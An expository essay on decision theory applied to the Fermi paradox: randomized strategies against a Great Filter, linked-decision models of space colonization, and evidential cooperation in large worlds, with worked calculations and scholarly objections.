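Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose trying to escape the filter with a random choice, as Ahmed's traveller tries to escape Death. If every carefully reasoned plan leads to the same unknown mistake, a random plan might avoid it. Assuming that humanity has learned to coordinate globally, it could let a random generator decide which technologies to develop and which to give up, for example nanotechnology, synthetic biology or high-energy physics experiments.

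Turchin and Yampolskiy call this method a last resort, or "plan D". For a case where 100 earlier civilizations died and a wrong random choice is always fatal, they recommend making about seven random yes-or-no choices, which allow 128 combinations. They estimate that humanity's chance of survival would then be about 1 per cent at best.

Their upper limit is based on the absence of visible civilizations. If the method saved one civilization in ten, about ten of the hundred would have survived, and humanity would probably see them. The chance of all hundred dying is 1 in 38,000 if each had a 10 per cent chance of survival, but 37 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance. This reasoning assumes that the earlier civilizations also randomized. If they all followed their best judgement, their deaths are no evidence of how well randomizing works, and humanity's chance could be higher or lower than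 1 per cent. If they did randomize, humanity would be following the same policy, though its random choice might still be different.

Randomizing could itself kill civilizations. If humanity gives up technologies at random, it might lose the one it needs to survive. If nearly all civilizations randomize, most die because they passed over better plans, and the fear of the filter becomes self-fulfilling. Turchin and Yampolskiy therefore suggest a "meta-random" strategy, in which a civilization first tosses a coin to decide whether to randomize or follow whatever plan looks best. A single civilization can't improve its own odds this way, because its chance of survival is the average of its chances under the two plans. But civilizations as a group no longer all depend on the same kind of plan.

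All these arguments assume that many civilizations came before humanity and died, which may not be true. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* points out that scientists are extremely uncertain about how often life and intelligence arise. Given the full range of plausible estimates, rather than a single best guess, it is unsurprising that we see no other civilizations, even though the average number across that range may be high.

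### Two civilizations that try in turn

Vladimir Slepnev, commenting on an earlier post by Turchin with the same title, gave a simpler example. A student has to guess which fruit the examiner is thinking of, and knows that an equally clever student has already guessed wrong. The other student probably said "apple", so she should say something else. Slepnev first concluded that randomizing never makes sense, because some fruit must always be the best guess. He changed his mind when he considered students who don't know whether they are going first or second. If they choose their policy before they know anything about their position, they should randomize.

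The same thing can happen with civilizations. Suppose there are only two, and the later one gets to try only if the earlier one fails. Exactly one of two options works, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Neither civilization knows whether it is first or second, and both follow the same rule. The later civilization would therefore repeat the earlier one's mistake, so the chance that either succeeds is 0.6 if the rule is "choose A" and 0.4 if it is "choose B".

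Now suppose each chooses A with probability q. If A is the option that works, both fail with probability (1 − q)². If B is, both fail with probability q². The chance that one of them succeeds is therefore

0.6[1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.4[1 − q²] = 0.4 + 1.2q − q².

The slope is 1.2 − 2q, so the best q is 0.6, and the chance of a success is then 0.76.

Randomizing lowers the earlier civilization's chance of success from 60 to 52 per cent, because it sometimes chooses the less promising option, but raises the later civilization's chance from zero to 24 per cent. It therefore suits anyone who wants some civilization to succeed and doesn't mind which. It also suits a selfish civilization that knows it has a turn but not which one. In 100 repetitions of this history, civilizations that always chose A would have 140 turns and 60 successes, a success rate of 43 per cent. With q at 0.6, they would have 148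 turns and 76 successes, or 51 per cent.

A selfish civilization would still prefer to deviate alone. If the other civilization keeps q at 0.6, one that always chooses A succeeds on 57 per cent of its turns. If both reason this way, their success rate returns to 43 per cent. A civilization that cares only whether somebody succeeds gains nothing by switching alone, because the chance that somebody succeeds stays at 0.76. The same is true of copies who share a payoff.

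If the civilizations knew their order, the earlier one could choose A and the later one B, and one of them would be certain to succeed. Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest they could also use the time since the beginning of the universe, which they could measure without being in contact. For example, the rule might be to choose A before a certain date and B after it. If the date falls between the two civilizations, success is certain. If both are on the same side of it, and either side is equally likely, their chance of success averages 0.5. The rule therefore does better than randomizing if the date separates them more than 52 per cent of the time.

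### When all civilizations make the same decision about space

Paul Almond, who wrote about evidential decision theory (EDT), proposed that a civilization should use its similarity to others instead of escaping it. Humanity would adopt a policy of staying invisible to any civilization with a similar policy. Adopting this policy would be evidence that others had done the same, so the sky might look empty because they are hiding rather than dead, which is good news under EDT. But if a deadly technology lies ahead, hiding does not make it safer, so Almond's proposal is open to Lewis's charge of managing the news.

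*Linked decisions an a “nice” solution for the Fermi paradox* credits Almond with a related idea and turns it into a game. A large number N of civilizations get the chance to colonize space, one after another. Each attempt has the same probability p of success. Success brings a reward, failure brings a loss, and staying at home is worth zero. The first success ends the game, so a civilization that gets a turn knows that nobody before it has succeeded. It doesn't know p or its place in the order. All the civilizations make the same decision.

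If they all stay at home, the lack of earlier successes is no evidence about p, and an attempt could be expected to succeed with a probability equal to the mean of p. If they all try, a civilization with i predecessors knows that all i of them failed, which had probability (1 − p)ⁱ. Before taking that into account, it thinks every place in the order equally likely. If u(p) is the density that describes its initial beliefs about p, it should multiply u(p) by

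1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹,

which is very close to 1/p when N is large. Its new density is therefore u(p)/p, divided by the mean of 1/p so that the total is 1. To find the expected chance of success, it multiplies this density by p and adds up the results. The two p's cancel, and since u(p) adds up to 1, the answer is

1 ÷ (mean of 1/p).

The expected chance of success for a civilization that gets a turn is never higher than the mean of p, and it is lower whenever p is uncertain. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.9, if space is easy to colonize, or 0.1, if it is hard, so that its mean is 0.5. On average, about 1.1 civilizations try in the easy case and ten in the hard case, counting the one that succeeds. Nine in ten of the civilizations that get a turn are therefore in the hard case, and the expected chance of success across all those that get a turn is 0.18.

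If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, its mean is 0.55. The mean of 1/p is ln 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.56, so the expected chance of success is 0.39 if everybody tries. With even stakes, where a success gains as much as a failure loses, this reverses the decision, because an attempt gains 10 cents per dollar staked at 0.55 but loses 22 cents at 0.39. The civilizations should stay at home, even though they have no reason to think that space is hard to colonize while they do so.

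If p has any positive density at zero, the mean of 1/p is infinite, and the expected chance of success falls to zero as N grows. The post concludes that, if there are enough civilizations, they should never try, however large the reward. But the number required can be very large. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected chance is still 19 per cent with 100 civilizations and 7 per cent with a million. At 7 per cent, trying is worthwhile if the reward is more than about thirteen times the loss.

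The derivation assumes that p is the same for every civilization, as it might be if the difficulty lay in physics. If each civilization's chance depended only on its own politics or biology, other civilizations' failures would not be evidence about that chance, and the estimate would stay at 0.55. The derivation also assumes that civilizations don't know their place in the order. A civilization that knew it was first could also keep the estimate of 0.55, while one that knew of a single failed predecessor should put its chance at 0.40.

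The calculation also makes a less obvious assumption about how a civilization should reason from the fact that it has a turn. It favours low values of p because more civilizations get a turn when p is low. This reasoning is straightforward if all N civilizations exist anyway and wait to see whether their turn comes. But an early success might prevent later civilizations from existing, and the calculation then requires something like the self-indication assumption. In *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu and Shulman (2021) describe this assumption as the rule that one is more likely to exist in worlds where more observers have exactly one's own observations.

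Thirders in the Sleeping Beauty problem reason this way. In *SIA doomsday*, Katja Grace uses the same assumption to argue that most of the Great Filter probably lies ahead of humanity. Xu and Shulman think the possibility that we live in a simulation undercuts her argument.

A halfer would get the opposite result. As in the driver's case, she leaves the probability of each complete history unchanged and considers herself equally likely to be any civilization that gets a turn in it. If the first attempt succeeds, no other civilization gets a turn, so she must be the successful one. With p between 0.1 and 1, she puts her chance of success at about 0.70 if everybody tries, so deciding to try raises her estimate. Strangely, even if she knew that p was exactly 0.5, she would put her own chance at 0.69.

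One can defend the reciprocal of the mean of 1/p without settling that dispute. If every civilization tries, one eventually succeeds, after an average of 1.56 failures. If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the civilizations together lose more than they gain. A civilization that chose its policy before knowing whether it would ever get a turn would therefore stay at home. This assumes that each civilization cares only about its own success, as the post's author confirmed when a reader asked. If they valued one another's successes, a single success might be worth many failures.

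According to the post, civilizations' decisions are probably not perfectly linked, since this would require very similar goals within each civilization and between them. If the link is weaker, deciding to try may no longer be bad news. Suppose there are a million civilizations, and one in a hundred tries to colonize space whatever the rest decide. By the time a typical civilization gets its turn, thousands have probably tried, unless one has already succeeded. A civilization that gets a turn should therefore expect a success rate of about 0.39 even if it decides not to try. With even stakes it still shouldn't try, but its decision is now almost no evidence about how hard space is to colonize.

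## Cooperation with many distant, weakly correlated agents

Even a very weak correlation can affect what an agent should do if it holds with enough other agents at once. Oesterheld relied on this in his 2017 paper, which argued that the universe is probably vast and that distant parts of it contain great numbers of agents who think about odd decision problems much as people do, though people will never be able to contact them. Some of these agents, like some people, care about what happens in places they can't reach. If a person furthers these agents' values when doing so requires little sacrifice, her choice is evidence that they are furthering hers. Oesterheld called this idea multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

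In one of his examples, a woman cares only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains where she lives. She can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 by her values, or help build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such a society. In another part of the universe, an agent who cares mainly about art lives in a world that already has plenty of it but also has wars and loneliness. That agent could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little. Both would be better off if each worked on what the other values.

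Neither will ever find out what the other did. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, an online essay that answers common questions about the idea, contrasts this with acausal trade, in which agents reach deals by simulating one another. Acausal traders usually want to verify that the other side is cooperating, but agents who practise ECL don't need to. The woman may also help agents who can't help her in return, because her doing so is evidence that others, whom she can't help, are helping her.

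### The arithmetic

Suppose there are N distant agents. The evidential correlation between the woman's choice to help and each of theirs is d, each one's help is worth b to her, and helping costs her c. If she helps, she should expect N·d more of them to help than if she doesn't. EDT therefore recommends helping when

N · d · b > c.

If N is 1,000,000, b is 0.001 and c is 1, any correlation above 0.001 is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In Hofstadter's two-player game, she would have needed a correlation of at least 1/3. Agents whose choices are unrelated to hers don't affect the calculation, and Oesterheld is willing to assume that they make up 99.99 per cent of all agents. If the remaining agents number a billion, and her cooperation makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more cooperators.

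The same value of d can describe very different gambles. Suppose 1,000 of the million agents are near copies of her and the others choose independently. If she helps, there will almost certainly be about 1,000 more helpers than if she doesn't. Now suppose instead that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all million reason exactly as she does, and that otherwise none do. The average is still 1,000 more helpers, but 999 times in 1,000 she helps and gets nothing in return. Critics might compare this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. Oesterheld replies that ECL is different, because the gain is nearly certain if the distant agents' decisions are mostly independent of one another. That is a good answer for the near copies, but it is less convincing for someone who doubts that ECL works at all, since that doubt applies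 to all the agents together.

Nobody has measured any of the four inputs. The woman can at least estimate c, because she knows what she would otherwise do with her resources. N depends on the size of the universe and how often intelligent life arises. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents for simplicity, although he thinks a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite. Oesterheld suspects there is no simple general way to work out d. And b depends on whether distant agents can discover what she values and act on it.

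A larger N doesn't automatically make helping more worthwhile, because b may shrink as N grows. If each agent helps one other chosen at random, and the help is worth B to whoever receives it, the woman can expect only about B/N from each helper. N then cancels out, and she should help if d·B exceeds c. Oesterheld's own example calculation has this feature. In the million-agent case above, each helper gives up 1 to provide a benefit of 0.001 to each of a million agents, or 1,000 in all. Helping looks attractive there largely because the total benefit is a thousand times what the helper gives up.

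### Agents who share her values

The condition N·d·b > c also leaves out a cost. Some of the agents who reason like the woman probably want what she wants, and without ECL they would be working for it already. If she turns to helping others, that is evidence that they are doing the same. Suppose M agents share her values, her correlation with each of them is d′, and each one who switches sets her values back by c. Helping is then worthwhile only if

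N · d · b > c(1 + M · d′).

The table keeps the earlier values of N, b and c, and sets her correlation with agents who have other values at 0.01.

| Agents who share her values | Her correlation with them | Expected benefit of helping | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 101 |

Once M·d′ is large, a bigger universe no longer strengthens the case for cooperating, because it multiplies both sides of the inequality. The decision then depends on how her correlation with agents who have other values compares with her correlation with those who share hers.

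Treutlein gives an example with two types of player, in which players of the same type always act alike. A player who cooperates gives 2 to every player, including herself. A player who defects gives 3 to every player of her own type, including herself, and nothing to the other type. Suppose she faces one other player, who is equally likely to be of either type. Even if she is certain that he will match her whatever his type, she should defect, because she gets 4 if she cooperates and an average of 4.5 if she defects (3 from her own act and an average of 1.5 from his). With m other players who all match her, she gets 2 + 2m by cooperating and an average of 3 + 1.5m by defecting, so cooperating is better if there are more than two others.

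She might also divide her resources. Suppose each agent has one unit to spend, and spending x on some set of values is worth √x to those who hold them. Agents on both sides think that a share p of the correlated agents hold the other side's values. If they all give away a fraction s, each side can expect, per agent,

(1 − p)√(1 − s) + p√s.

This is greatest when s is p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²).

| Share with the other values | Best fraction to give away | Gain over giving nothing |
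|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Treutlein credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease". As potential partners become rarer, an agent has fewer of them to help it, and each one gives less. The gains shrink more slowly if returns are logarithmic, because the first resources spent on neglected values then do much more good than the last ones spent on familiar values.

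### Taking the benefit without contributing

Some distant agents may help the woman's values whatever she does, so she might hope to accept their help and keep her own resources for herself. Oesterheld considers a player called Dennis who has a similar idea in the game from the opening section, where each of twenty players either gives $2 to everyone else or takes $5. If everyone gives, each gets $38. Dennis would get $43 if he alone took the money, so he proposes the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But he wants the exemption so that he can have the others' gifts as well as his own $5, and every other player has the same reason to exempt themselves. If they all do, each gets $5.

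Dennis's plan might still work if the others share only part of his reasoning. Suppose the million distant agents all accept the case for helping, but only some of them consider an exemption. When the woman exempts herself, she saves 1 and should expect to lose 0.001 for each agent who takes this last step too, so she gains only if fewer than 1,000 of them do. An odd private whim might be rare enough, but a wish to gain at other people's expense is probably far too common, and looking for a rarer excuse leads to the regress described in the previous section.

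Better information can also make free-riding safe. In another of Oesterheld's stories, a player is about to post her "C" when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost flawless, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice is now hardly any evidence about theirs, so under EDT she should defect and expect $7 instead of $2. However, the postal worker tells every player what to expect, which is why so many of them defect. She could profit from such knowledge only if the others were cooperating, which would require that they lacked this knowledge or had committed themselves beforehand.

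Unequal power can also give an agent a reason not to cooperate. Suppose a strong agent follows the rule "the weak give and the strong keep". A hundred other strong agents reason as she does, and each one's help would be worth 0.005 to her. If the weak agents' choices are independent of hers, she loses at most 0.5 in help from the other strong agents and saves 1 by keeping. But the weak agents can work out what strong agents are likely to do without observing them. They may then help one another instead, in which case she gains little.

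### Beliefs that depend on one's own act

Spohn's dependency equilibrium, introduced in the opening section, can describe ECL because it allows for correlated choices, which Nash equilibrium does not. Suppose two players of Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma both assign these probabilities to the possible outcomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2/7 | 1/7 |
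| **Player defects** | 1/7 | 3/7 |

If a player cooperates, the chance that the other does too is 2/3, so she expects $2. If she defects, the chance that the other cooperates is only 1/4, so she gets $5 a quarter of the time and $1 otherwise, which also averages $2. Neither act has a higher expected payoff than the other, and the same is true for the other player, so this shared belief is a dependency equilibrium.

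If a player is sure to cooperate, the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects is undefined. Spohn therefore treats certainty as a limit. Suppose both players cooperate with probability (r − 1)/r and both defect with probability 1/r. However large r is, cooperating is worth $3 and defecting $1. As r grows, these beliefs approach certainty that both cooperate, so mutual cooperation counts as an equilibrium. If the remaining probability went instead to outcomes where one player defects alone, defecting would be worth $5, but the definition requires only that some sequence of beliefs supports the equilibrium.

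Dependency equilibrium is a very permissive concept. Spohn proved for two-player games that any outcome at least as good for both players as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extended the result to games with many players who are unsure of one another's values. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, so the theorem shows that cooperating can be consistent with EDT but gives no reason to hold the beliefs that make it so. Treutlein thinks it is too restrictive to assume that all players share one belief, unless something such as repeated play or mutual simulation leads them to it. He also proves that if the players treat their actions as independent throughout, the only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria.

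### Choosing a compromise without talking

Distant agents who agree to cooperate in principle still have to decide how much to do for whom. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem, even though no bargaining takes place. In one example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so x units from either of them are worth √(2x) to him. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.2.

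Many arrangements would leave both Alice and Bob better off. The Nash bargaining solution selects the one that maximizes the product of their gains. Here, Alice spends about 1.8 of her 10 units on Bob's goals, and Bob spends about 3.2 of his 5 units on hers. Alice then gets 11.3 and Bob 3.8. If distant agents all worked out this solution and saw it as the obvious one, they could coordinate on it without communicating. But other solutions exist, and an agent who picks a different one may not produce the evidence she hopes for.

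Oesterheld proposed that everybody should maximize the same weighted sum of everybody's utilities, with no bias towards their own. Suppose each of two agents can either take 10 for herself or give the other 11. If both count their own gains as worth 20 per cent more than the other's, both take the 10, although each would have received 11 if both had given. Treutlein agrees that an efficient compromise requires a common weighted sum. He objects to some of the methods Oesterheld considered for setting the weights, because they can leave an agent worse off than without a compromise, and that agent would then have no reason to take part.

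A subgroup might also do better by cooperating only among its own members, as the weak agents did when the strong ones kept everything. Treutlein finds that the Nash bargaining solution doesn't always prevent this. He proves that a stable compromise always exists if each agent's contribution to the others' utility adds up, provided that members of a breakaway group expect the least helpful response that outsiders could efficiently make in pursuing their own goals. If the outsiders instead stop cooperating and look after themselves, there may be no stable compromise, because cooperation between two agents can harm a third.

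### When the correlation runs one way

So far, the woman's choice and the others' choices have been equally strong evidence about each other. When they aren't, she should follow the rule Finnveden drew from the case of Alice, Bob and Carol, and help those whose choices are evidence about hers. He also shows how such one-way correlations can arise. Suppose the three sit in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on the right. Before choosing, each is told what that person did, except that one of them, picked at random, goes first and gets a made-up report.

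Carol sits to Alice's right, so Alice usually knows what Carol chose, and her own choice gives her little further evidence about it. But she hasn't seen what Bob, on her left, will do, and only Bob can send her money. If her choice has a correlation above 0.1 with Bob's, she should pay for Carol's $10, however little evidence her choice gives her about Carol's. The two correlations can correctly differ because Alice has information about Carol's choice but not about Bob's.

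Finnveden thinks this kind of one-way help makes sense only if the chain of evidence forms a circle or goes on forever. If Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's but nobody's choice is evidence about Alice's, she has no reason of this kind to help anyone.

Finnveden has also asked whether people's choices are evidence about those of later AI systems. An essay on this question, *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?*, is listed in *Overview*, an ECL reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organization. If an AI system learned to reason largely from human writing, a person's choice might be some evidence about the system's choice. But if the system already knows from records what people did, its own choice gives it no new evidence about theirs. By Finnveden's rule, people would then have no reason of this kind to help the system. The system would have such a reason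 to help people only if a longer chain led back from its choice to theirs, perhaps through distant AI systems that have never observed humanity.

### Objections

A follower of causal decision theory rejects evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) because her choices can't causally affect distant agents. Before being copied, she would commit to cooperating with her copies, just as she would commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem before the prediction was made. But as Oesterheld points out, this reason to commit doesn't extend to distant agents, because they aren't copied from her.

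Someone who is unsure which decision theory is right might treat ECL as a wager. If helping sacrifices 1 unit of value and brings an evidential benefit of 10, she should help if she is more than 10 per cent confident in EDT. Treutlein thinks that with enough agents, any confidence in EDT above zero might be enough. This reasoning requires her to weigh value under one theory against value under the other, and a committed follower of CDT may see no reason to do that.

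A more damaging objection is that agents who reason alike also tend to want the same things. Jim argues in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* that two agents whose decisions are linked probably owe this to a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, which will have shaped their values too. He asks whether Alice's choice after lunch is more likely to match that of Alice before lunch or that of a random believer in superrationality somewhere in the universe. He thinks even the earlier Alice might choose differently, since a change of mood can alter how a person weighs an argument. Jim wrote the essay in 2023 and warned when he later posted it that it didn't necessarily reflect his current views.

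DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, reaches a similar conclusion about people and early AI systems. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, M·d′ may exceed N·d by so much that the woman should pursue only her own goals.

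Oesterheld answered an earlier form of the objection by arguing that the same decision theory is compatible with almost any values. This makes it likely that correlated agents with other values exist, but doesn't show how common or how strongly correlated they are. He could add that a billion weakly correlated strangers count for more than a thousand near copies. But a universe large enough to hold more such strangers would presumably hold more near copies too.

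Even if there are enough such strangers, the woman has to know what they want. Oesterheld thinks studying biological and cultural evolution can provide weak evidence about this. He favours measures that many kinds of agent would welcome, such as promoting cooperation and moral reflection. Jim doubts that anyone can predict the values of the agents correlated with her without simulations far more accurate than people could run. He thinks someone who acts on a rough guess is more likely to make a sacrifice for nothing than to gain.

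Some correlations might also be negative, so helping would be evidence that others don't. Oesterheld considers this unlikely for most agents, since one agent's cooperation, like one blue chip from an urn, should normally raise the estimate of how many others cooperate. Negative correlation is also mathematically limited. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always act alike. More generally, if n agents are all equally likely to cooperate, their average correlation can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), because the variance of the number of cooperators can't be negative. On average, one agent's cooperation can therefore indicate at most one fewer cooperator among the others, but as many as n − 1 more.

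The limit applies to all the others taken together, so it doesn't rule out a strong negative correlation with some of them. Suppose the agents form two equal groups with different values, and each group always does the opposite of the other. The correlation is +1 within a group and −1 between groups, which the limit allows. An agent who helped the other group would then have evidence that everyone with her values was doing the same and that nobody in the other group was helping in return. This pattern would be strange, but we can't rule it out without knowing something about how the agents reason.

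The inequality assumes that the woman knows the correlation, d, before she chooses, but Treutlein sees no clean way to separate estimating d from making the choice. To estimate it, she has to consider how a similar agent in a somewhat different situation would decide, while that agent is trying to work out the same thing about her. What each concludes may depend on how the other is disposed to respond.

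### The present state of the research

Treutlein's model leaves several problems open, including how to handle infinitely many agents and agents who begin with different beliefs. It is also unclear what each agent would do without ECL, and the gains from ECL depend on this. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* is the first of a series of posts on what ECL would mean in practice, and CLR's site hosts DiGiovanni's sceptical essay of December 2025. CLR and its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute, did some of the work on the reading list, but CLR now says that ECL is "not currently one of our research priorities".
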